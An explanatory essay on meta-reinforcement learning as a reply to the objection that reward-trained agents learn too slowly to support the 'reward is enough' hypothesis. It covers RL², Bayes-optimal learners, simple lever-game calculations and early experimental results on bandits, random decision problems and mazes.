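# Meta-reinforcement learning as evidence that reward can select for fast learning

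## What is the objection from slow learning, and what is the reply?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 2021 four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed that the pursuit of reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. A common objection is that systems trained on reward learn far more slowly than people do. Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, suggests a reply. It applies reinforcement learning over many tasks, and although this training is slow, it produces a system that can learn new tasks quickly.

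### Reward, return and sample efficiency

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else, usually including the agent's own body if it has one. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. In an Atari video game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the points just scored.

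The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Its return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with distant rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns observations into actions, and training adjusts them by small amounts over many steps.

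Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, where experience is measured in steps of interaction rather than time. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, needs more games than human champions to reach their level, though *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with learning much faster because it overtakes them in days where they need years. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2019 review by Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, reports that early deep reinforcement learning systems needed many orders of magnitude more data than human experts to play chess or Atari games at expert level.

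Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) measured the gap in playing time in *RL²*, one of two papers that introduced meta-RL with recurrent neural networks. The leading Atari agents of the day needed tens of thousands of attempts at a single game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play. The human player in the same comparison had two hours, so the ratio is nearly 480 to one. Duan and colleagues use the word "mastering", which suggests more skill than the player reached in that time. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that even agents that score many times higher than this player remain far below human world records.

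The Atari figure is also out of date for the best agents. A standard test now allows 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play, on 26 games that do not call for advanced exploration or memory. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) measured 0.84 for an existing agent, BBF, and 0.96 for their extension of it, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play. Both scores average only the middle half of the runs, which leaves out the games where the agents do worst. Still, on this set of games the best agents now need roughly as much play as the human did.

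Elsewhere the gap is still wide. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people 100 seconds on each of eight small video games, explaining only the controls, and trained agents from scratch on the same games with two standard algorithms. The better algorithm needed a million steps to match the average person on a clone of Flappy Bird and 81 million on a platform game called coinrun. On two of the eight games, neither algorithm caught up. Truong and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not tune the algorithms to each game, so a specialist could probably lower these numbers, but it would take a great deal of tuning to bring 81 million steps anywhere near 100 seconds.

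Botvinick and colleagues give two reasons why such agents learn slowly. The changes to the weights have to be small, because large ones overwrite what the network learned earlier. A generic network also starts with very weak assumptions about what it will meet, so it has to rule out a huge range of possibilities that a person would never consider. Duan and colleagues mainly blame the second cause, which they describe as the lack of a good prior, meaning what a learner assumes about a task before it has any experience of it. A person playing a new video game, for example, already expects that objects persist, that falling is bad and that keys open doors.

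### The hypothesis and the conjecture

In *Reward is enough* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind propose the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving an agent's single goal of getting as much reward as it can from its environment. Their main example is a squirrel. To keep hunger down, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals who might steal them. In a rich enough environment, all these abilities help the squirrel eat, so none of them needs its own goal.

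*Reward is Enough* proposes that the abilities will arise as by-products of pursuing many different and quite simple rewards. It sets aside the trivial version of this idea, in which a designer induces almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles might work, it suggests, since an agent that pursued it well enough would end up using tools, persuading people to help and perhaps founding a company to collect pebbles. This hypothesis about what the pursuit of reward brings about differs from Richard Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis, which says that reward can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) examines Sutton's claim.

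The hypothesis leaves open how to build a good reward-maximiser. Silver and colleagues add a separate conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. Learning speed matters much more to the conjecture than to the hypothesis. An agent that needed a trillion years of practice to maximise reward well would be consistent with the hypothesis, but useless as a route to artificial general intelligence.

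"Reward is enough" offers no theoretical guarantee that agents trained on reward will be sample-efficient. How fast abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into the agent, and the paper acknowledges that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

They also address the worry that reward may provide too little information to learn from. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long argued a version of this. LeCun (2022) estimates in lecture slides that reward gives a learner a few bits of information on some samples, while learning to predict the next frames of a video gives millions of bits on every sample. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* similarly estimates that when a language model must write more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) before it finds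 out whether its answer was right, training yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Learning is harder still when rewards are rare. According to *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the hypothesis turns the discovery of cognitive abilities into a problem of extremely deep exploration, and an agent that has not yet found any reward has almost no information about how to change.

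Silver and colleagues answer that an effective agent can learn from more than the reward itself. It can learn to predict its future return and use those predictions as a signal at every step. In chess, for example, the reward comes only at the end, but the agent can learn immediately from a move that raises its predicted chance of winning from 50% to 70%. An agent can also learn to predict its observations and use those predictions to plan, or learn by watching others. Silver and colleagues concede that sample efficiency in complex environments remains a hard problem, and say they prefer to face it directly.

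This is a reasonable answer, and the recent Atari results partly support it. According to Feigenbaum and colleagues, the BBF agent also trains on an extra objective, predicting its own later internal representations, which improves its use of data. But BBF's designers chose that objective and added it to the reward. If much of an agent's learning comes from extra objectives, it is less clear in what sense reward was enough.

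### Innate and learned knowledge

Silver and colleagues say reward can explain learning, among other abilities, and they divide an agent's knowledge into innate and learned. An agent has innate knowledge before any experience. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn what lions do. An agent needs learned knowledge when it cannot know in advance what it will face. A human might be born among the polar bears and ice of the Arctic or the lions and mud of Africa, and no brain could store instructions for every life it might lead. The richer and longer-lasting the environment, the more an agent relies on learned rather than innate knowledge.

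Innate knowledge must come from a source other than the agent's own experience. Silver and colleagues name evolution for animals and design for artificial agents. They add that useful prior knowledge is hard to construct, which limits how much a designer can supply.

Meta-RL gives artificial agents a further source of innate knowledge. It runs one learning process inside another. The outer loop is the slow training that changes an agent's weights to raise reward across many tasks. The inner loop is the fast learning that the trained agent does on one new task, in its memory, with its weights fixed. Whatever the outer loop has put into the weights is innate for the inner loop, because it is there before the new task starts. The outer loop acquired it from experience and reward, not from a designer, much as evolution may be said to have done for the gazelle.

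An agent with fixed weights can still learn under the definition of an agent that Silver and colleagues use, because it chooses each action on the basis of its whole history of observations and actions. An agent following a fixed rule of that kind can take one action at the start and a different one after ten failures. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, a reply to the 2021 paper, points out that engineers often train a network, freeze it and go on calling it a reinforcement learning agent, although the frozen network no longer takes in rewards and so cannot learn from them. The meta-RL agents of Duan and colleagues can still learn from reward after training ends, because it remains one of the network's inputs.

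### The two arguments

LeCun (2024) writes in *Objective-Driven AI* that reinforcement learning "requires insane amounts of trials", whereas animals and humans learn new tasks very quickly. This contrast can be used as an objection to the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

1. Learning new tasks from little experience is one of the abilities that make up human intelligence.
2. Agents trained to maximise reward usually need far more experience than people to reach the same level on a new task.
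3. So training on reward has not produced this ability, and there is reason to doubt that it can.

Defenders of the hypothesis can hardly reject the first premise, because Silver and colleagues themselves write that an animal facing injury, drought or an invasive species must adapt quickly. They can instead use meta-RL to dispute the step from the second premise to the conclusion.

1. The slow agents start each task from scratch, while people bring a prior to it.
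2. Slow training on reward across many tasks can give an agent a prior too, along with a way of learning in its memory.
3. An agent trained in this way can learn a new task from little experience.
4. So the slowness of training on reward does not show that reward cannot produce a fast learner.

Botvinick and colleagues make this reply in defense of deep reinforcement learning as a model of the human mind. They also argue that fast learning necessarily relies on earlier slow learning. If so, we should expect a long period of slow training behind any fast learner, including humans. This general principle is harder to establish than the reply. Much of BBF's speed on Atari, for example, comes from techniques that researchers worked out by hand. The reply needs only some cases in which slow training on reward produced fast learning.

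### Three claims the reply may be making

People who cite meta-RL in defence of the hypothesis may be arguing for quite different conclusions, and evidence that would settle one may not settle the others.

The possibility claim, that maximising reward can produce a fast learner, is the most modest. A single clear case would establish it. The agent would have to improve from one attempt to the next on tasks kept out of its training, with its weights fixed during the test. A high score on the first attempt could mean only that the task resembled an old one and called for no learning. Some critics of the hypothesis would already accept a good part of this claim. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that a single number cannot capture the many objectives of an intelligent agent, but they agree that reward is enough for knowledge and learning. They doubt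 that it is enough for generalising to new tasks, because an agent that has only ever seen one reward signal has no basis for adapting when the signal changes. That reason is weaker against meta-RL, where what earns reward can differ from one training task to the next.

The attribution claim is that reward, rather than something else the designers supplied, explains the fast learning. This is closer to what the hypothesis says, and a successful demonstration is not enough to support it. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) complains that Silver and colleagues' 2021 paper offers no specific evidence and repeatedly concludes that reward is enough because known solutions are consistent with that idea. The same complaint could apply to meta-RL, because its designers choose the training tasks and their order and give the network a memory. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, write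 mainly about one agent in one rich environment. To support the attribution claim, experimenters would have to vary these design choices one at a time and check whether the network still learns fast. They would also have to train the same network on the same tasks with a signal other than reward. If that worked equally well, reward would be one of several sufficient training signals.

LeCun agrees with Duan and colleagues that background knowledge makes quick learning possible, and his slides describe infants learning an enormous amount about how the physical world behaves. But he expects machines to get most of their background knowledge by learning to predict what they observe, and very little from reward. So he could accept that meta-RL agents learn fast and still deny that reward is the main source of a good prior.

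Finally, the practical claim is that meta-RL can, with a feasible amount of training, produce agents that learn as fast and as broadly as people do. The conjecture about building general intelligence depends on something like this claim. Alexander observes that reinforcement learning might be a path to general intelligence but not a practical one for humans, if we are unable to design good enough agents. He is referring to the difficulty of design, but the amount of experience required raises the same problem. To test the practical claim, we need to count all the steps the outer loop uses and compare that total with the number and variety of new tasks the agent can then learn quickly. An agent that trains for billions of steps and afterwards learns only close relatives of its training tasks would be proof of the possibility claim but little evidence for the practical one.

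## How can slow training on reward produce a fast learner?

RL², introduced by Duan and colleagues, gives an agent several attempts at each of many tasks. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm but trains the agent to maximise its total reward over all the attempts at a task. An agent that uses its early attempts to find out how a task works will do better in the later ones, so under the right conditions training on this total rewards learning. The name refers to one reinforcement learning algorithm producing another. A slow algorithm written by people trains a network until the network's own activity works as a fast one.

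### The RL² procedure

The agent is a recurrent neural network. Besides its weights, such a network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and carries over to the next. The hidden state serves as its memory. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. The training program draws a task at random from the task distribution, for example a maze with a particular layout and target, and sets the hidden state to a standard starting value.
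2. The agent begins a session of several attempts at this task. At each step the network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that equals 1 if an attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise. It updates its hidden state and gives a probability for each possible action, and the program picks an action according to those probabilities.
3. When an attempt ends, the task starts again from the beginning but the hidden state carries over. What happened in the first attempt can therefore affect what the agent does in the second.
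4. After the last attempt, the program clears the hidden state and draws a new task.
5. Once the program has collected a batch of sessions, the outer loop changes the weights slightly, in the direction that raises the total reward of a session.

Duan and colleagues call an attempt an "episode" and a session a "trial". Their outer loop used Trust Region Policy Optimization, a general-purpose algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same method with a different standard algorithm. Both groups tested the trained agent on newly drawn tasks with its weights frozen.

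The reward input lets the agent tell good actions from bad ones during a session. When Wang and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else, performance on their test problems fell to chance.

### The objective

In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E_{M∼p} E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N | M, π_θ ]

Here p is the task distribution, M is a task drawn from it, and N is the number of steps in the whole session, with all its attempts. The policy π_θ gives the probability of each action aₜ as a function of the history so far:

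aₜ ∼ π_θ(a | hₜ), where hₜ = (x₁, a₁, r₁, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ)

and each x is an observation. The end-of-attempt flags belong to the history too.

The ordinary objective adds up the rewards from a single attempt at one task. The meta-RL objective, J, averages over many tasks and adds up the rewards from several attempts at each. An agent that spends its first attempt searching a maze and reaches the target late loses some reward, but it can make up for this by going straight to the target in every later attempt. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that leaves the first few attempts out of the sum. Training then favours riskier exploration, because reward lost during those attempts doesn't count against the agent.

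Beck and colleagues also point out that meta-RL is a special case of a familiar problem, acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is which task the agent is facing. The agent sees where it is in the maze but not the layout or the target's location, and it has to infer these from the results of its actions. The best policy for such problems generally depends on the agent's history and not only on the latest observation, so the network needs a memory.

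### Two levers

A small example shows how maximising J can produce learning. Each task has two levers. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the good lever is equally likely to be the left or the right. The agent has n pulls per session, and γ is 1, so all pulls count equally.

An agent that always pulls the left lever earns n in half of the tasks and nothing in the rest, which makes n/2 on average. An agent that learns also has to guess on its first pull, and earns 1/2 on average. But that pull reveals which lever is good, so it earns 1 on each of the n − 1 pulls that remain:

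- Fixed choice: n/2
- Learner: 1/2 + (n − 1) = n − 1/2
- Value of learning: (n − 1/2) − n/2 = (n − 1)/2

With ten pulls, the learner earns 9.5 and the fixed choice earns 5.

The outer loop can reach the learner's policy in small steps. Let q be the probability that the agent stays with a lever that just gave a reward and leaves one that did not. An untrained network that pulls at random has a q of 1/2. On every pull after the first, the chance of choosing the good lever is q, so the expected total reward over n pulls is 1/2 + (n − 1)q. With ten pulls, raising q by 0.01 adds 0.09 to the expected total, and every small increase in q raises that total until q reaches 1.

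Reward "selects" for learning only in the sense that the outer loop follows the slope of J, making a single network more likely to respond to a history in some ways and less likely to respond in others. Unlike natural selection, this process has no population of agents that compete and reproduce. A single network climbing a slope can also get stuck in ways that depend on where it started.

### When reward does not favour learning

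The agent learns in this game only because of how the game is set up. The table shows how changing one feature at a time affects the expected total. Sessions have ten pulls unless the table gives another number.

| Change to the game | Best policy without learning | Best policy with learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9.5 |
| The left lever is always the good one | 10 | 10 |
| Only one pull per session | 0.5 | 0.5 |
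| The agent's memory is empty before each pull | 5 | Impossible |
| A light marks the good lever | 10 | 10 |

If the left lever is always good, the outer loop can store the answer in the weights, and there is nothing left to learn during a session. If the left lever is good with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, the best fixed choice earns pn on average, and a learner that tries the left lever first earns n − (1 − p). Learning therefore adds (n − 1)(1 − p) to the average reward. With ten pulls and p = 0.9, it adds 0.9, a fifth of what it adds in the original game. The number of different tasks matters less than how much the best action varies between them. Training on a million mazes would not reward learning if the way out were always the first door on the left.

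With only one pull, the agent gets the information too late to use it. If its memory is emptied instead, the reward for learning is as large as before, but the agent can't earn it. In RL², the network also receives its last action and reward as inputs, so these would have to be removed too. In such a simple game, they are enough for even a network with no memory to choose the next lever.

The light removes the reward for learning in a less obvious way. The agent still has to learn what the light means, but it can do so once, in the outer loop, and then read the answer from the light at the start of every session. Beck and colleagues call training with labelled tasks multi-task reinforcement learning and describe it as generally an easier version of meta-RL. They add that a label helps with a new task only if it is informative enough. If tasks were labelled with arbitrary serial numbers, a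 new number would give the agent no information about the task, and it would have to learn from experience again.

Maximising reward favours fast learning if the best behaviour differs between tasks, the agent cannot tell at the start which task it faces, the session is long enough for the agent to use what it finds out, and the network can carry information from step to step. The experimenters impose these demands in RL², and Silver and colleagues expect a rich natural environment to impose similar ones.

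Even when all four conditions hold, learning may lose more reward than it gains. The two-lever game is unusually favorable to learning because, at even odds, the first pull loses no expected reward. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies a game in which exploring does lose reward on average. One lever always gives a reward of 0. The other gives an average reward of μ, with random variation from pull to pull, and μ varies from task to task around −1. The uncertain lever is therefore usually the worse choice, though in some tasks it is better.

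A simplified version of their calculation shows why session length matters. Suppose that a single pull reveals μ, and that μ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The exploratory pull loses 1 unit of reward on average. Afterwards the agent returns to the uncertain lever only if μ is positive, which adds about 0.083 per remaining pull, averaged over all tasks. Exploring therefore increases expected total reward only if more than 12 pulls remain. If the standard deviation is 2, the gain is about 0.40 per pull and three remaining pulls are enough.

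Lange and Sprekeler worked out the full version, in which the agent may need many pulls to estimate μ. They found a sharp threshold between conditions in which the best policy explores and conditions in which it never pulls the uncertain lever. Longer sessions and more variation between tasks favour learning, while noisier payoffs favour the fixed choice. When they trained RL² agents under a range of these conditions, the agents explored roughly as much as the best policy does, and not at all where it never explores.

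Lange and Sprekeler found the same pattern in a small maze with a modest reward in a fixed place and larger rewards in places that changed between tasks. Agents trained on short sessions kept returning to the modest reward, while agents trained on longer sessions searched for the larger ones. They conclude that innate behaviour should include what works everywhere, and also responses to things that vary if an individual would take too long to learn about them. The newborn gazelle's flight from lions would be an example.

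### The ideal solution

A Bayes-optimal learner maximizes the expected reward J for a known task distribution. So if the network can represent the policy that maximizes J, and training finds it, the trained network is a Bayes-optimal learner. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out this argument for networks with memory.

The connection with Bayes' rule comes from the hidden task. The same history can arise in several tasks, and the agent has to respond to it in the same way in all of them. Its best response is the one that gives the highest expected reward over the rest of the session, averaged over those tasks according to how probable each one is given the history. In lever games, as Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, write it, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities as

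p(M | h) ∝ p(M) × p(r₁ | a₁, M) × p(r₂ | a₂, M) × …

The first factor, p(M), is the prior, which in meta-RL is how often the outer loop draws the task. The remaining factors measure how well the task predicts the rewards the agent has received.

Suppose the good lever pays 1 on 80% of pulls and the bad lever on 20%. Before the first pull, the odds that the left lever is the good one are even. Each time it pays, the odds are multiplied by 4, so they become 4 to 1 after one payout and 16 to 1 after two. Each failure divides them by 4. Pulls of the right lever have the opposite effect. An ideal agent can judge which lever is better from one running count of this evidence, without remembering the whole history.

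An RL² agent isn't programmed to keep this count or told the probabilities. The outer loop only draws tasks and adjusts weights. Over many sessions, these adjustments shape how the hidden state responds to each reward, until it serves the same function as the count. This is a practical advantage because, according to Beck and colleagues, methods that carry out the Bayesian calculation explicitly are tractable only in simple problems unless they make strong approximations, whereas meta-RL needs only sample tasks.

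The prior also explains the speed. In the original two-lever game, the agent can settle on a lever after a single pull because in its training a lever that gave a reward once always did so again. A general-purpose algorithm would need to keep testing, since it has to allow for levers that give rewards only sometimes. But the same assumption reduces the agent's reward when it is wrong. Suppose an agent has learned to stay after a win and switch after a loss, and then meets one lever that gives a reward on 80% of pulls and another that does so on 60%. It would average about 0.73 rewards per pull however long it played, whereas staying with the better lever would average 0.8.

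Beck and colleagues describe a trade-off in which meta-RL learns new tasks from less data, but needs a great deal of data for training and loses some generality. They also note that it shifts much of the human effort from designing a learning algorithm to designing the training tasks. This matters for the attribution claim because whoever chooses the task distribution also chooses the prior that an ideal agent would acquire.

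In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on 14 small problems with known ideal solutions. Four were two-lever games with random payoffs. In the other ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as a series of coin flips. Each session lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learner on all 14 problems.

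Mikulik and colleagues also trained a second network to translate the trained agent's hidden states into the states of the ideal learner. The translated states led to the same outputs, which suggests that the trained agent keeps track of the same quantities as the ideal learner. Translation worked less well in the other direction, probably because the trained networks store more than they need. For instance, the ideal predictor is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, since only the totals matter, but a trained network may represent the two sequences differently.

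These results support the theory about as well as small problems can. But on the ten prediction problems, the training signal was prediction error, not reward. Networks with memory can therefore become near-ideal learners by training on either signal, and the Bayesian account does not by itself give reward a special role.

### Why training may fall short of the ideal

Mikulik and colleagues state that their conclusion holds only if the network can represent the ideal policy and training converges to it. For larger problems neither is certain, and usually nobody can calculate the ideal policy to compare the network with it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) presents as an important question whether neural networks come close to the Bayesian solution at all, or mostly work in a suboptimal way that Bayesian theory describes poorly.

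Binz and Schulz trained RL² agents on two-lever games while restricting how much information the network's weights could hold. The most restricted agents chose noisily, according to which lever had given more reward on average. Agents with more capacity also took into account how uncertain their estimates were, as a good explorer should. All the agents trained on the same tasks and for the same reward, so the difference in how they learned came from the network's capacity.

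Training on reward can also fail to find a policy that the network is able to represent. In Duan and colleagues' hardest lever problem, the RL² agent earned less than a near-ideal strategy designed by hand. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate that strategy, it did as well as the strategy itself.

One reason is that J can have more than one peak. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting points under conditions just past their threshold for learning to be the better policy. Some explored and learned, while others avoided the uncertain lever altogether. Further from the threshold, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. For a network that never explores, a little exploration may only reduce reward, because the network cannot yet use what it finds. It can therefore stay on the lower peak even though a better policy exists. This problem does not arise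 in the two-lever game with certain payoffs, because the total rises steadily with q.

Researchers have also tried to improve meta-RL by adding a training objective besides reward. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) combines meta-RL with modules that learn to predict future observations, and reports internal representations closer to those of an ideal learner. As with the BBF agent on Atari, reward alone would not explain this improvement.

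### Other designs

RL² is not the only form of meta-RL. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish memory-based methods, which started with RL² and led to DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent, or AdA, from gradient-based methods, which started with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML). In MAML the weights do change on a new task. The agent collects some experience with its starting weights φ and then takes an ordinary reinforcement learning step,

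φ′ = φ + α∇J_M(φ)

where J_M is the expected return on task M, ∇J_M is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop adjusts φ so that the return after this step, J_M(φ′), is as high as possible on average over tasks. In the two-lever game, good starting weights would make the agent try both levers and then shift sharply towards the good one after a single update.

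MAML's update rule is general, so it can in some conditions keep improving on tasks outside its training distribution. But MAML must collect whole attempts before it can update, whereas an RL² agent can change its behaviour after a single step. Beck and colleagues therefore see RL² as the more direct approximation to a Bayes-optimal learner, but think it has more difficulty when test tasks differ from training tasks.

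In LPG, MetaGenRL and similar methods, the outer loop learns the update rule itself, or parts of it, such as the objective that an agent's weight changes should increase. The goal is a general-purpose algorithm that could replace hand-written ones, and the tradeoff is much slower learning. An agent that uses such a rule may need thousands of attempts at a new task, whereas RL² and MAML are designed to need only a handful.

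## What did the first experiments show?

The first evidence for recurrent meta-RL came from small tasks. In 2016, Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI compared RL² with hand-written learning algorithms on classic problems, then tried it on mazes. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind mainly asked whether an agent would exploit regularities shared by its training tasks. The weights were frozen during testing, so any improvement within a session had to come from the inner loop.

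### Lever games and random decision problems

In Duan and colleagues' lever games, each lever pays either 1 or 0, and its chance of paying is a random number between 0 and 1 that stays fixed for the session. The agents had 5, 10 or 50 levers and 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Their rivals included three well-known strategies:

- UCB1 takes each lever's average payoff so far, adds a bonus that is larger for levers it has rarely pulled, and picks the highest total.
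- Thompson sampling makes a random guess at each lever's payoff, in line with the evidence so far, and picks the lever with the best guess.
- The Gittins index gives each lever a score that combines its expected payoff with the value of finding out more about it. This is the optimal strategy for a game that never ends and in which later rewards count for less.

The experimenters gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins strategy the true distribution of payoffs and tuned the settings of the other strategies separately for each game, so RL² was compared with strong alternatives.

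The random decision problems are harder because actions have lasting effects. Each problem has ten states and five actions. Each pair of state and action has its own average reward and its own probabilities of leading to each state, and these rewards and probabilities change from session to session. An attempt lasts ten steps. The strongest competing algorithms were BEB, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and OPSRL, an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling.

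The table shows the average total reward per session.

| Task | Session | Random choice | Best hand-written rival | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers | 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 (UCB1) | 6.7 |
| 50 levers | 10 pulls | 5.1 | 6.6 (UCB1) | 6.8 |
| 50 levers | 100 pulls | 49.8 | 85.2 (Gittins) | 84.9 |
| 50 levers | 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 (Gittins) | 438.9 |
| Decision problem | 10 attempts | 100.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
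| Decision problem | 50 attempts | 499.7 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| Decision problem | 100 attempts | 999.4 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

In short sessions, RL² did as well as the other algorithms tested or better. With five levers and ten pulls, it scored slightly above the Gittins strategy, which earned 6.6. That margin is too small to mean much, but an agent can beat Gittins in a short game. Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* that the Gittins strategy is optimal only for an endless game, so an agent trained for exactly ten pulls can gain by settling on a lever sooner.

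RL²'s lead in the short decision problems is larger and probably has a similar cause. Ten attempts give the agent 100 steps to learn about the 50 combinations of state and action. That is an average of two visits to each, too few for any method to estimate the whole problem. Duan and colleagues think RL² did better because it stopped exploring earlier.

In long sessions, RL² fell behind some hand-written methods. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, its improvement over random choice was about 88% of the Gittins strategy's. In decision problems with 100 attempts, it finished 3% behind OPSRL, and three other hand-written methods also beat it.

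### The cause of the shortfall

The shortfall could mean that the network was unable to carry out a better strategy, or that the outer loop failed to find one. In the imitation test mentioned earlier, the same network architecture matched the Gittins strategy after training on recorded Gittins games, so there are weights that would have let the network play the long game well, but training on reward did not find them.

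This is unsurprising, because the imitator receives a correct answer for every pull, whereas the reward-trained network has to work out which of 500 choices raised or lowered a noisy total. Duan and colleagues conclude that the outer loop's optimiser was the immediate bottleneck. The test is encouraging for the possibility claim, since a better optimiser might close the gap. It is less helpful to the attribution claim, because the better learner in this game came from imitating an algorithm that people had designed.

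The architecture matters too, even when it has enough capacity, evidently because some networks are easier for the same optimiser to train. Mishra and colleagues kept the optimiser but replaced the recurrent network with one that can access earlier steps directly, without compressing everything into a hidden state. In the game with 50 levers and 500 pulls, the average rose only from 438.9 to 442.6. With 1,000 pulls, it rose from 847 to 890, compared with 944 for Gittins.

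In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) attribute more of the problem to the network's task, which is to interpret an ever longer list of raw experiences. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm alongside the network during each session and gave the network that algorithm's running estimates of how good each action was. This raised reward in long sessions, but it also brought back some of the hand-written learning algorithm that RL² was meant to replace.

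### Mazes

Duan and colleagues' maze task is closer to how people explore a new place. The agent sees a small colour image from its own point of view and has to find a target. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 per step and 0.001 for bumping into a wall. In each session, it gets two attempts of up to 250 steps at the same maze, with the target in the same place. The experimenters trained the agent on 1,000 combinations of layout and target position and tested it on another 1,000.

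On the test mazes, the average successful path fell by a quarter, from 52.4 steps in the first attempt to 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of mazes, the second path was no longer than the first. A general skill at finding targets would not make the second attempt shorter than the first, so the improvement must come from what the agent remembers about the particular maze. When Mishra and colleagues ran an agent that moves at random through similar mazes, it took about 188 steps in each attempt.

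In most sessions the agent went straight back to the target, but sometimes it forgot where the target was and started searching again. When Duan and colleagues allowed more than the two attempts it had trained with, the average path grew slightly, to 43.9 steps by the fifth. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, its average path still fell from 180.1 steps on the first attempt to 151.8 on the second, though only 71.4% of its second paths were no longer than its first.

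These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights. Mishra and colleagues' architecture did better, cutting the path from 50.3 steps to 34.8 in small mazes and from 140.5 to 105.9 in large ones. Part of the forgetting was therefore due to the earlier network rather than to meta-RL in general.

### Learning to use the structure of a task

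The payoffs in Duan and colleagues' lever games are unrelated to one another, so an agent can exploit little beyond the range of payoffs and the length of the game. Wang and colleagues began with a similar game of two independent levers and 100 pulls. Their agent lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB but more than the Gittins strategy. Wang and colleagues then tried games with hidden regularities, which hand-written algorithms usually ignore.

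In one set of games, the two levers' chances of paying always add up to 100%. Suppose one lever pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the first pull of the left lever fails, the right lever is nine times as likely as the left to be the better one. UCB estimates each lever's chance separately, so it doesn't use results from the left lever to update its estimate for the right.

In games with linked levers, agents trained on such games did better than agents trained on independent levers, and they came close to the Gittins strategy. But when Wang and colleagues tested them on independent levers, they did worse than the agents trained on independent levers. One would expect this if their speed comes from a prior, because a wrong prior reduces reward.

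The benefit extended to some games outside the training distribution. Agents trained on levers with reward chances of 25% and 75% also did well when the chances were 40% and 60%, which makes the levers harder to tell apart. Training on the harder games transferred poorly to the easier ones.

**A lever that gives information.** The next game has eleven levers and five pulls. One lever pays 5 and nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount shows which lever pays 5, so a payment of 0.3 means lever 3. Since the eleventh lever never pays more than the others, an agent that looks only one pull ahead will avoid it. But an agent that pulls it first and then uses the information earns an average of 20.55, while one that searches the other ten levers, and stays with the best one if it finds it, averages 11.

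Wang and colleagues' agent learned to give up some immediate reward to get the information, and then to use it. Thompson sampling searched among the ordinary levers, even though the experimenters had given it the true prior. UCB tries every lever once before repeating any, so it used all five pulls on different levers, even when it had already found the one that gives a reward of 5.

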